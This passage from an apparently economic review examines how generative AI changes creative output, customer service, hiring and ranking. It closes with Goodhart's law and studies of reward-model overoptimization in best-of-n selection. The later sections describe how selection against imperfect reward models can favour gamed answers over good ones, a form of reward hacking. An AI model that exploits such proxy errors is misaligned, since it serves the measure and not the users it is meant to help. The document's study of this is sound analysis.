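All these studies infer quality mainly from what people buy or rate. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (2025), Chen, Gong and colleagues had experts judge it directly. In August and September 2024, they asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. They randomly assigned 51 artists to work without AI both times. The other 168 could use an image generator for the second picture, and 79% of them did. At least five experts scored each picture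 without knowing who had made it or how, and the best pictures won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan.

Chen and colleagues also used recordings of the artists' work to have the unfinished pictures scored at 15-minute intervals. With AI, the average picture reached 53 points out of 100 in the first 15 minutes, a level that took an hour without it. Progress then slowed sharply, and by about 60 minutes further work brought no measurable improvement. Many artists stopped at that point. Among those who worked the full 150 minutes, pictures made with AI were no longer significantly better than those made without it.

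Access to AI cut working time by 24 minutes on average. Quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. About 64% of artists did better on their second picture. Most of the 36% who did worse had also spent less time on it.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a loss of motivation, but it could equally be a sensible decision to stop when more work brings little improvement. Their own analysis supports that reading, since artists weighed time against improvement in much the same way with and without AI. Either way, artists who could have used AI to make a better picture mostly used it to finish sooner, even though there were prizes for the best work. Illustrators who earn a flat fee per picture would have even more reason to finish sooner. However, the image generator dates from 2024, and a newer one might raise the level of quality at which progress stalls.

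### Music uploads and listening

AI-made tracks passed half of daily uploads to Deezer, a French streaming service, in July 2026. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) puts the number of AI-made tracks at 90,000 a day. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that they still had little effect on what people played.

The gap between uploads of AI music to Deezer and listening reflects the company's filter as well as people's taste. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer keeps every track it identifies as fully AI-generated out of its recommendations, more than 42 million of them by October. Most listeners have never had a chance to reject these songs. Some uploads may not be meant for listeners at all, since Deezer has had to plan removals of tracks linked to fraud.

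Deezer also measures the AI share with its own detector and advertises its filter to customers. It therefore has a reason to publicise both a large number of AI uploads and a low share of listening, but only Deezer has access to the full data.

Listeners are poor judges of how much AI music they hear. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users did not think they had any fully AI-made music in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Deezer's own records show that 57% do. The two figures come from different groups, but if the groups were alike, at least 31% of users would have such music without realising it. A single track is enough to count, so AI music could still be a small share of what people listen to.

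The result could mean that the songs were good enough for people to keep. But 72% of users also said they want to know when a service recommends fully AI-made music, and some of them might choose differently if they knew.

### Social feeds

As with uploads to Deezer, the AI-made share of posts on social media doesn't measure how much AI content people see, because the ranking algorithm determines how many people see each post. The share of views could be far lower than the share of posts, or far higher if AI-made posts are good at attracting clicks. The source of the count also matters, because a company that sells AI detectors benefits from a high figure, while a platform that promises to keep AI content out benefits from a low one.

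AI posts can affect other people's posts even when nobody is buying anything, as on Pixiv, a site where people post anime- and manga-style art. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied posts there before and after the launch of a prominent AI image generator, focusing on established creators who did not make AI their main tool. After the launch, illustrators posted significantly less, and their posts got less attention from viewers. Comic artists were affected less, because a comic needs a consistent style from one image to the next.

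Illustrators who drew characters from series that AI users also favoured cut back the most. Kim and colleagues found that illustrators with more exposure to AI began to avoid the tags common on AI images and to draw from a wider range of series. This helps rule out a general decline in interest in the site as the cause, since that would have affected illustrators more evenly.

Established novelists on Amazon kept up their output, while illustrators on Pixiv and human artists on the stock-image platform reduced theirs. One plausible reason is that AI images compete more directly with human images than AI books do with human novels. A reader who follows a novelist wants that novelist's next book, but someone scrolling through pictures of a favourite character may be content with any good one. The effect on audiences also depends on which artists cut back. On the stock-image platform it was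 probably the weaker ones, so buyers would lose little. If Pixiv's better illustrators are the ones posting less, its viewers are losing work that the extra AI images may not replace.

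## Services and expert work: cheaper, better or newly available

Customers who dislike an AI service often can't go back to the old one, as readers who dislike AI books can. A company that automates its helpline, for example, usually closes part of the old one. Whether customers end up better off depends on what they had before the AI, which may have been anything from an expert's help to no help.

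### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace workers but raise productivity only slightly. In their framework, automation has a displacement effect, which takes tasks away from workers, and a productivity effect, which creates demand for other work because doing tasks more cheaply makes the economy richer. The productivity effect is proportional to the cost saving, so a machine that costs only slightly less than the workers it replaces displaces as much labour as a much cheaper machine but creates much less demand for other work.

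Suppose paying a person to answer a customer's call costs 5. If a machine answers it equally well for 0.50, each call frees 4.50 for lower prices or other spending. If the machine costs 4.80, each call frees only 0.20, and the person still loses the work. But if the machine costs 3 and wastes ten minutes of the caller's time, worth 2.50, the full cost of the call rises from 5 to 5.50. The firm automates anyway, because it saves 2 and the caller bears the 2.50 in lost time.

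Acemoglu and Restrepo's example of so-so automation is automated customer service, which they say people generally consider low-quality. They wrote in 2019, before chatbots built on large language models, and gave no measurements. Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) reports that Acemoglu now worries more about so-so automation than about AI powerful enough to take everyone's job, which would at least raise productivity a great deal.

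Since the saving depends on the wage, the same machine can be so-so in one country and very useful in another. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, give rough estimates of what job interviews cost. An interview by a human recruiter costs $2.48 in a low-wage market and $6.37 in a high-wage one, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor. At $3.03, an AI interview costs more than a recruiter's in the low-wage market but less than half as much as a recruiter's in the high-wage one.

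The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, more than many offshore human agents cost. It expects AI vendors to stop subsidising their prices and firms to use AI for more complex problems. The forecast has little published evidence behind it, but if it is right, a lot of automated customer service will save firms very little.

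### Why a firm may let quality slip

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence showed why the threat of losing customers can be too weak to stop a firm from offering worse service. A firm that charges everyone the same price has to worry about its marginal customers, the ones closest to leaving, but it can ignore how much the others dislike a change, provided they stay.

Suppose a company has 100 subscribers and could save $400 a month by replacing its support staff with AI. The service would then be worth $6 a month less to the average subscriber, but only $2 less to those closest to cancelling, because they rarely contact support. The company can keep all 100 subscribers by cutting its monthly price by $2, which costs it $200 and leaves it $200 better off. The subscribers lose service worth $600 and get $200 back, so they are $400 worse off, and the company and its subscribers together lose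 $200 a month.

In symbols, let *P*(*x*, *q*) be the price at which *x* people will buy a service of quality *q*. A small improvement in quality lets the firm collect

*x* · ∂*P*(*x*, *q*)/∂*q*,

which is the marginal customer's valuation of the improvement multiplied by the number of customers. The improvement is worth

∫₀ˣ ∂*P*(*v*, *q*)/∂*q* d*v*

to all the customers together. For a given number of customers, the firm provides too little quality if the average customer values an improvement more than the marginal one does. If the marginal customer is the fussier of the two, it provides too much.

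Firms seem more likely to provide too little customer support than too much. People deciding whether to sign up have not needed help yet, and those who rely on it would often find it hard to leave because they have built their routines around the product. The argument is weaker where customers can easily switch to a rival, or where the firm can sell different levels of service, such as a more expensive plan with human support.

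Unlike Spence's customers, buyers of legal, medical or financial advice often can't judge its quality even afterwards. Economists call such services credence goods. A patient who recovers may not know whether the treatment worked or the illness passed by itself. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) argue in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* that AI services share this problem, because buyers can't easily predict how often a system will make things up. Their example is DoNotPay, which called itself the "world's first robot lawyer" and, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, falsely claimed that it could replace human legal expertise. Many of its customers would probably have written their own letter or given up rather than hire a lawyer over a small dispute, so even mediocre help might have been useful. But the false claim made it hard for them to know when to look for something better.

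Competition doesn't always make AI services better. Qian and colleagues model two firms that pay to adapt the same general AI model with their own data and sell the result. Stronger price competition lowers what each firm earns from a better product, so each invests less in adapting the model. In this model, policies that promote price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while policies that promote competition on quality always help them. Cheaper computing also makes consumers better off, so the model doesn't support a general claim that low costs ruin quality.

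### Fewer contacts as a proxy

A company that sells shoes loses money on each call to its helpline, so it often optimizes for *deflection*, the share of customers who contact support and never reach a human. It can raise deflection by solving customers' problems or by making a human hard to reach, and the metric doesn't distinguish between the two. Optimizing for deflection therefore pushes towards too little help, whereas optimizing for engagement, as websites funded by advertising do, pushes towards too much use.

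*Customer Service Operations* (2026) models how this works in a chatbot, drawing on interviews with a support company. Developers give the chatbot a limited number of ways to try to solve a problem. Because the chatbot's time costs almost nothing, it tries them all before passing the customer to a person. It also can't make a "warm" transfer, in which the first agent stays on to explain the problem to the next.

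Suppose the chatbot has five fixes to try, each takes three minutes, and each works for 20% of the customers who still have a problem. After 15 minutes it has helped 67% of customers. If half of the others have given up by then, the company counts them along with the customers who were helped and records a deflection rate of 84%. Adding a sixth fix that never works would raise this rate if more people gave up while trying it. The company can partly correct for this by counting customers who come back with the same problem, but that misses anyone who has stopped trying.

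A company can also ask experts whether customers got what they needed. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with an AI support agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent made at least one error in handling the customer's needs in 9.3% of conversations, compared with 25.9% in the control group. Most of the improvement came from fewer actions unrelated to what the customer wanted. In the five weeks after the company deployed the agent, it handled 84 to 88% of conversations automatically, up from 81% in the experiment, and customer satisfaction held steady. Developers can evidently automate most conversations and still improve the help customers get if they measure that help separately.

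### AI that assists human agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. During chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents worked faster and gave better support, while the best agents worked slightly faster but gave slightly worse support.

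In a working paper by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), customer service agents with two months' experience and an AI assistant did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. Customers also became less likely to ask for a supervisor. They would otherwise have had the same agent without the assistant, so the improvement was substantial for anyone who got a beginner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant learned the best agents' habits and passed them on. Agents who had used it remained more productive than before even when it was out of service, so some of these habits seem to have lasted.

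*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit from a randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024. The experiment gave some customer service agents, who handled refunds, returns and similar problems, access to an AI assistant. Access shortened chats by 1.1% and raised customer ratings by 0.04 on a five-point scale, but it did not change the number of customers who came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that company rules fix which solutions an agent may offer, and the assistant didn't alter those rules.

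As in the first study, the weakest agents gained most. Ratings rose by 0.81 for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. The size of these changes is hard to believe. The lowest-rated agents used the assistant in only 39% of their chats, so if it caused the whole rise, ratings for those chats must have risen by an average of about two points out of five. Part of the pattern may arise because agents' ratings tend to return toward their usual level after an unusually good or bad month. The drop in quality among the best agents is more credible because both studies found it. Ni and colleagues found that when the top agents used the assistant, they spent more time away from the chat and replied more slowly in its later stages.

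### AI that replaces human agents

Alibaba also tested an AI agent that talked to customers itself. In August 2024 it randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent on simple, standardized problems and handle all other chats themselves, while another 345 workers handled every chat without it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simple chats became 16.8% shorter and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, but ratings fell by 0.41 out of five.

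Wang and colleagues then matched 11,069 chats that the AI began with similar ones that people handled from start to finish:

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.86 |
| Worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
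| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

Human help worked well when the problem was technical. When the software brought in a worker because the customer was already annoyed, the worker sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution, and the chat usually went badly. But these chats were rare, and the chats that the AI finished alone account for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings when each drop is weighted by its share of chats.

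Those chats are the best in the experiment as measured by deflection, because no human took over and they were very short. Repeat contacts also suggest that the AI solved these problems as well as a person would have, though the comparison probably favors the AI because it excludes chats that went badly enough to trigger an alarm. Only the ratings show that customers disliked something, and customers rated just 17% of all chats in the experiment. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the AI's manner. The drop is too large to dismiss, though a customer who wants a refund may not care much about manner.

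The experiment also helped customers whose chats the AI didn't handle. With less routine work, the supervising workers gave more attention to their other chats, which became slightly shorter and whose ratings rose by 0.09. Because these made up 94% of all chats, the experiment shortened the average chat by 3.2% without a measurable change in overall quality. Roughly speaking, service got worse for people with simple problems and better for people with complicated ones. That balance could change if the AI were eligible for more than 6% of chats, though newer systems may also be more pleasant to deal with than this one from 2024.

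Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with it as with people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one, but kept the AI assistant. Its customers had previously had human agents, so a fall in quality was a loss to them. The 2024 and 2025 statements are both the company's own account, not the result of a trial. If both are accurate, the satisfaction scores did not measure some part of quality that the company later decided was worth paying for.

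### Job interviews

AI did better at interviewing job applicants, a task that many would consider harder. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse, but 9.73% of applicants in the AI group received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month.

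More offers don't prove that the interviews were better, since recruiters may have been more lenient with applicants they had not met. They gave higher scores to people the AI had interviewed, even though those people did slightly worse on a language test. Later results make leniency a less likely explanation. If it had let in people too weak for the job, they would probably have left sooner or performed worse, but Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a newer version of the study, report no fall in productivity among those hired. They attribute the gain to consistency. Each recruiter interviews differently, while the AI covers the required topics more regularly and still adapts its questions to the applicant.

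The alternative to the AI was a human recruiter with the same list of topics. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, though they found the AI less natural. Reports of gender discrimination were less common with the AI (3.3% against 6.0%). However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems.

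The AI interviewed people sooner, but recruiters then took longer to review the results. Among remote applicants who were eventually hired, the median time from interview to decision rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days, and the whole process lengthened from 19 to 22 days. Automating the interviews had created a backlog at the review step, much as the publisher's cheap articles needed expensive checks.

This is good evidence that AI can replace a person and improve the result, though the finding may not apply to other jobs. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended.

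### When the alternative is no help

Many people who want a therapist or a private tutor can't get one, so comparing AI with a good professional can be misleading. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues gave one group of adults a therapy chatbot for four weeks and put another group on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more in the chatbot group. This is the right comparison for someone who faces months on a waiting list, but not for someone whose insurer wants to replace a therapist with a chatbot, because the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a therapist.

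AI help with schoolwork can leave students learning less than they would without it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary school students an AI chatbot while they practised mathematics. These students solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than classmates who used only their books and notes, but scored 17% lower than the same classmates on a later exam without the chatbot. A second version, which gave hints that teachers had helped design, raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. A company that judged its tutoring system by practice scores would have considered both versions a success.

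### Work that nobody could supply before

Before November 2026, nobody could have bought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at any price. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers since it was posed in 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was therefore newly available, rather than a cheaper version of an existing service.

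This case is unusually favourable because, as with weather forecasts, people can check the results quickly and reliably. Nobody can check legal advice or therapy that way. Even in mathematics, though, people value more than correctness. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), published two months before the proof, 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solutions are only a proxy for understanding. A 17-million-line proof that no person can read adds little understanding by itself. But many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use those theorems without the assumption.

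## Why a larger supply puts more weight on the ranking signal

No program can reliably predict which of this month's 300,000 new e-books a reader will be glad to have read, even though a computer can check a 17-million-line proof. People choose from the few works that reach them, so as supply grows, whatever selects those works has more influence over what people get.

### Attention as the scarce resource

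The economist Herbert Simon made this point in a 1971 essay quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015). Simon wrote that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when information is abundant. Most of the burden of information therefore falls on its recipients. If a thousand people each spend ten minutes reading a free article, they spend about 167 hours in total.

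AI makes articles cheaper to write, but it doesn't give people more time to read them. Suppose a reader has time for ten articles a week. If 100 come out, a ranking that selects ten leaves out 90% of them, but a diligent reader could still skim all the headlines and choose differently. With 10,000, the ranking leaves out 99.9%, and the reader has little choice but to trust it.

Something similar has happened in hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short projects. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT came out and 63 afterwards. Employers considered about 12 applications per job before and 17 after, judging by their clicks, so the average share they considered fell by about 14 percentage points. The site ranks applications mostly by each worker's past record there, and a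 place near the top is worth more when the list is longer.

AI can also help people find more with the same amount of attention. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines what people opened on arXiv after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Compared with visitors from Google, those from Bing began to open books 26% more often, and also opened newer and less-cited work. Simon's test was that an information system saves attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A good search assistant meets that condition, unlike a program that writes articles.

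Finding out which new works are good takes attention too. A video platform can show each new video to a few people and promote the ones they watch to the end. *After One-Click Video* (2026) gives a worked example in which 5% of new videos are good and each video goes to 100 trial viewers, then to 500 and 2,500 if it keeps doing well. The total number of trial viewings is fixed, so each video gets fewer of them as supply grows. With three times as many new videos, the top group still consists almost entirely of good ones. With ten times as many, only about 12% of it is good. Even if good videos multiply as fast as the rest, a hundredfold increase leaves the top group about 10% good, compared with 5% for a random selection. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, and a platform could screen videos with software or set aside more viewings for trials. Without some such change, the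 platform has to rank more videos with less information about each.

### When effort stops signalling quality

Before AI, the effort of writing helped to some extent to sort people by ability. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a difficult action can reveal ability if able people find it easier than others do. An application letter written for a particular job can work this way. The employer has no use for the letter itself, but the care put into it suggests that the applicant would be a careful worker.

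Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how well each application fitted its job, on a scale from 0 to 18. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as asking for $25.67 less, on jobs where the average bid was about $149. By mid-2024, the same increase was worth only $14.85. Scores had also risen, from an average of 5.2 before ChatGPT to 11.9 for applications written with the site's own AI tool. Workers with higher scores used to be more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but in the later data the score no longer predicted this. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted it, but employers can't see how long that was. The signal had never taken much effort to produce, since applicants spent an average of a minute and a half reading the job post and replying.

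Employers seem to have turned to workers' records instead. Among the applications they considered, the value of a one-standard-deviation better reputation score rose from $27.96 to $46.24. The same score orders the list. Newcomers, who sent about a fifth of applications in the later period, have little or no record.

In a simulation of the same market, Galdin and Silbert removed the written signal completely. Employers then hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing, because wages fell by 5%. The simulation is a more extreme case than the data, in which the signal kept more than half its value.

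Fortune (2026) reports a similar finding by the economists Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye. An AI writing tool made cover letters better targeted, and well-targeted letters won more interviews, but employers stopped relying on letters as the tool spread. This support is only partly independent, because their study also used data from Freelancer.com.

Scientific papers show a similar change. Kusumegi and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. Researchers whose abstracts began to show signs of AI then posted more papers than similar researchers who had not adopted it: 36% more on arXiv, 53% more on the biology site bioRxiv and 60% more on the social science site SSRN. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers without signs of AI, but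 a lower chance for papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

The study can't establish that AI caused the reversal. Its detector misses heavily edited AI text, so the complex AI prose it catches may come from the authors who took the least care. The old signal was also unfair to some people. Output rose by as much as 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that writing in English had been holding many of them back. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge by the prose may judge by the author's reputation and university, which would favour people who are already well known.

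AI need not weaken every signal. In Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the researcher Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make people harder to tell apart or reveal skill more sharply, depending on the conditions. It might reveal skill more sharply where skilled people also get the most out of AI. On Freelancer.com, AI clearly made people harder to tell apart overall.

### What selection does to the top-ranked work

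If neither readers nor the effort of writing can filter out poor work, rankings have to depend more on measures of use such as clicks and ratings. The example below uses invented numbers to show the effect of a larger supply in that case.

Suppose a site has *N* works and shows visitors the one with the most engagement. A work's engagement is *Q* + *G*, where *Q* is its quality and *G* is *gaming*, meaning features such as a misleading headline that raise engagement but lower user benefit. User benefit is *Q* − *bG*, where *b* is the harm per unit of gaming. *Q* and *G* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so a work picked at random has an expected benefit of zero.

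With normal distributions, the best prediction of a work's benefit is its engagement multiplied by

cov(benefit, engagement) / var(engagement).

Because *Q* and *G* are independent, the covariance is var *Q* − *b*·var *G*. The top-ranked work has an expected engagement of sd(*Q* + *G*) × *m*(*N*), where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the two gives

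expected benefit = (var *Q* − *b*·var *G*) / sd(*Q* + *G*) × *m*(*N*).

The table sets *b* at 0.5 and var *Q* at 1.

| Number of works, *N* | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum, *m*(*N*) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |
| Benefit of the top work if var *G* = 1 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| Benefit of the top work if var *G* = 4 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.45 | −1.72 |

The number of works enters the formula only through *m*(*N*), which is positive whenever there is more than one work. A larger supply therefore can't turn a helpful ranking into a harmful one or the reverse. It amplifies the ranking's existing effect, whose direction depends on how engagement relates to benefit. With these numbers, the ranking helps users if the variance of gaming is below 2 and harms them if it is above 2.

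The site's operators would have trouble telling which situation they were in, because the top work's engagement rises by 54% in both when supply grows from 100 works to 10,000. Measuring quality alone wouldn't help either. With 10,000 works and var *G* = 4, the top work has an expected quality of 1.72, which is well above average, but its gaming does twice as much harm as its quality does good.

The benefit or harm also grows slowly with supply. A hundredfold increase in supply makes it only about one and a half times as large, whereas raising the variance of gaming from 1 to 4 reverses its sign. If AI changes the kinds of works people make, that could easily matter more than how many they make.

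### Goodhart's law

Problems of this kind are usually called *Goodhart's law*. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it to control the economy. The more familiar wording, popularised by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

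*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the *regressional* variant, choosing the highest scores also means choosing the largest errors. The top-rated dish on a recipe site is probably good, but it probably also happened to get generous raters. This problem affects every imperfect measure, though by itself it is mild. If gaming did no harm in the illustration (*b* = 0), users would always gain from a larger supply, but by less than you would expect from the engagement figures.

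The *extremal* variant occurs when a relation that holds for ordinary scores fails for very high ones. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. On the recipe site, a page left open for an hour may well mean someone is cooking from it, but a page left open for nine hours probably means someone forgot to close it.

The other two variants need somebody to act on the measure. In the *causal* variant, the person using the measure changes it without affecting the goal. A site might notice that good recipes attract many comments and start posting questions under every recipe, which brings in comments without improving the recipes. In the *adversarial* variant, other people respond to the measure for their own ends, as in the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Creators who adapt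 to a ranking can do the same, and *CHASE* (2026) studies what happens when a whole population of content is repeatedly adapted in this way.

A larger supply directly strengthens the regressional and extremal variants, because selection alone is enough to produce them. The harmful case in the table fits none of the four variants very well, because engagement was already negatively correlated with benefit (−0.32) before any selection, so there was no positive correlation for selection to weaken.

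### Best-of-n selection

AI developers face a small, measurable version of the same problem. In *best-of-n selection*, a language model writes *n* answers to a question, and a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks the one it scores highest. The answers are the supply, and the reward model's score is the ranking signal.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as *n* grows. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As the smaller models chose from more answers, the true score first rose and then fell. It closely followed the formula

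*d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and *d* measures how far selection has shifted the answers away from what the language model usually writes. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question and then tested it with up to 60,000.

Between *n* = 100 and *n* = 10,000, *d* rises by 51%, nearly the same as the 54% rise in *m*(*N*). The α term therefore grows much as it does in the illustration, and the β term is a further loss that the illustration leaves out. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute this loss to the extremal variant. If longer answers are usually better, for example, a reward model may learn to give them higher scores, even when the extra length no longer helps. The loss was smaller for reward models that were larger or had more training data.

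More recent results are more reassuring. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, choosing from up to 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct more often than average. The six exceptions all involved programming. One reward model did best when it chose between two answers, and its choices were correct 6 percentage points less often when it chose from 32. Three others did worse than a random choice even between two answers. One of those three had 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

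Still, 32 answers is far fewer than the number of works a feed can choose from. A flaw that affects only the top 0.01% of scores will rarely show up until there are about 10,000 candidates. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a ranking that works well at one scale will keep working at a larger one.

### Rare errors and heavy tails

Such flaws matter because an error can be too rare to affect an average and still determine which work comes first. Suppose *Q* and *b* are as before, but 999 works in 1,000 contain no gaming and the other one has *G* = 10. Across all works, the correlation between engagement and benefit is 0.89, so engagement looks like an excellent proxy. But the expected benefit of the top-ranked work is about 1.8 in a set of 100 works, −1.8 in a set of 1,000, and −3.5 in a set of 10,000. A set of 100 works has only a 10% chance of including a gamed one,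 but a set of 10,000 almost certainly includes several, and one of them will come first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses the term "amplification" for this process, in which selection makes a rare error common.

More generally, the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail determines whether pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the strong form). A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal.

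*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as the true value plus an independent error. If the error has a much heavier tail than the value, items with extremely high scores are on average no better than a random pick, because a huge score almost always reflects a huge error. If the error has a light tail, stricter selection keeps finding better items. Gui and colleagues add an intermediate case, the Laplace distribution, where the benefit of selection levels off.

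They also show that even normally distributed errors can make selection worse than picking at random if the worst items have the noisiest scores. That could well describe some online content. A careful history video may never attract a huge audience, while most conspiracy videos attract nobody and a few attract millions.

It is less clear whether real measures have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small reward models and found mostly light tails. Usage of creative works is extremely unequal, as the plays on Rhapsody showed, but that doesn't settle the question because the biggest hits may owe their position to quality, luck or gaming, and only gaming makes the listener worse off.

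### Where the illustration fails

The illustration gives everyone the same taste. If a feed can predict what each person likes, taste adds to both engagement and benefit, just as quality does. Giving taste a variance of 2 in the harmful case makes the benefit of the top work positive, at 0.95 with 100 works and 1.46 with 10,000. But such a feed may also predict which misleading headlines work on each person, which would increase the variance of gaming.

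Real feeds use more than one signal. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a weighted sum of scores as standard industry practice and tests a ranking that accounts for the values a post expresses. Suppose the site in the harmful case also asks users whether they were glad to have seen a work, and their answers equal its quality plus random error with a variance of 1. If the site gives these answers the same weight as engagement, the harm disappears. If it gives them twice the weight, the benefit of the top work rises from 0.61 with 100 works to 0.93 with 10,000. But a weighted sum is still a proxy and can have rare errors of its own. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces this kind of failure without eliminating it.

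The formula also assumes that the site measures engagement equally well regardless of how many works there are. If the number of trial viewers is fixed, measurements get noisier as supply grows. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.1 with 100 works and 10 with 10,000 works. In the favourable case, the benefit of the top work then falls from 0.87 to 0.56 instead of rising, and in the harmful case, the harm falls from 1.11 to 0.99. A larger supply amplifies the relation between engagement and benefit only while the site can still measure engagement well.

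Finally, the illustration keeps the variance of gaming fixed as supply grows. In practice, creators can see which works rank highly and change what they make.

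## How creators respond when ranking rewards engagement

A video maker who notices that shocked faces on thumbnails attract clicks can add one to the next video in minutes, while researching a better video may take weeks. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this choice as a game between creators who know how a platform will rank their work. The paper doesn't cover AI, but changing the costs in its model suggests what AI could do.

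### The game

The game has four steps:

1. Each creator makes one work, choosing its quality *Q* and its gaming *G*, and pays the cost of making it.
2. A user arrives, with some level of tolerance for gaming.
3. The platform rules out works that would leave this user worse off than doing something else. It recommends whichever remaining work has the highest engagement.
4. The user consumes the work if its benefit is at least zero, where zero stands for the user's best alternative.

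The creator of the recommended work earns 1. Quality and gaming both raise engagement, but gaming is the cheaper way to do it. In the simplest version,

benefit = *Q* − *G*/*t* + *a*,

engagement = *Q* + *G*,

cost = *Q* + *cG*.

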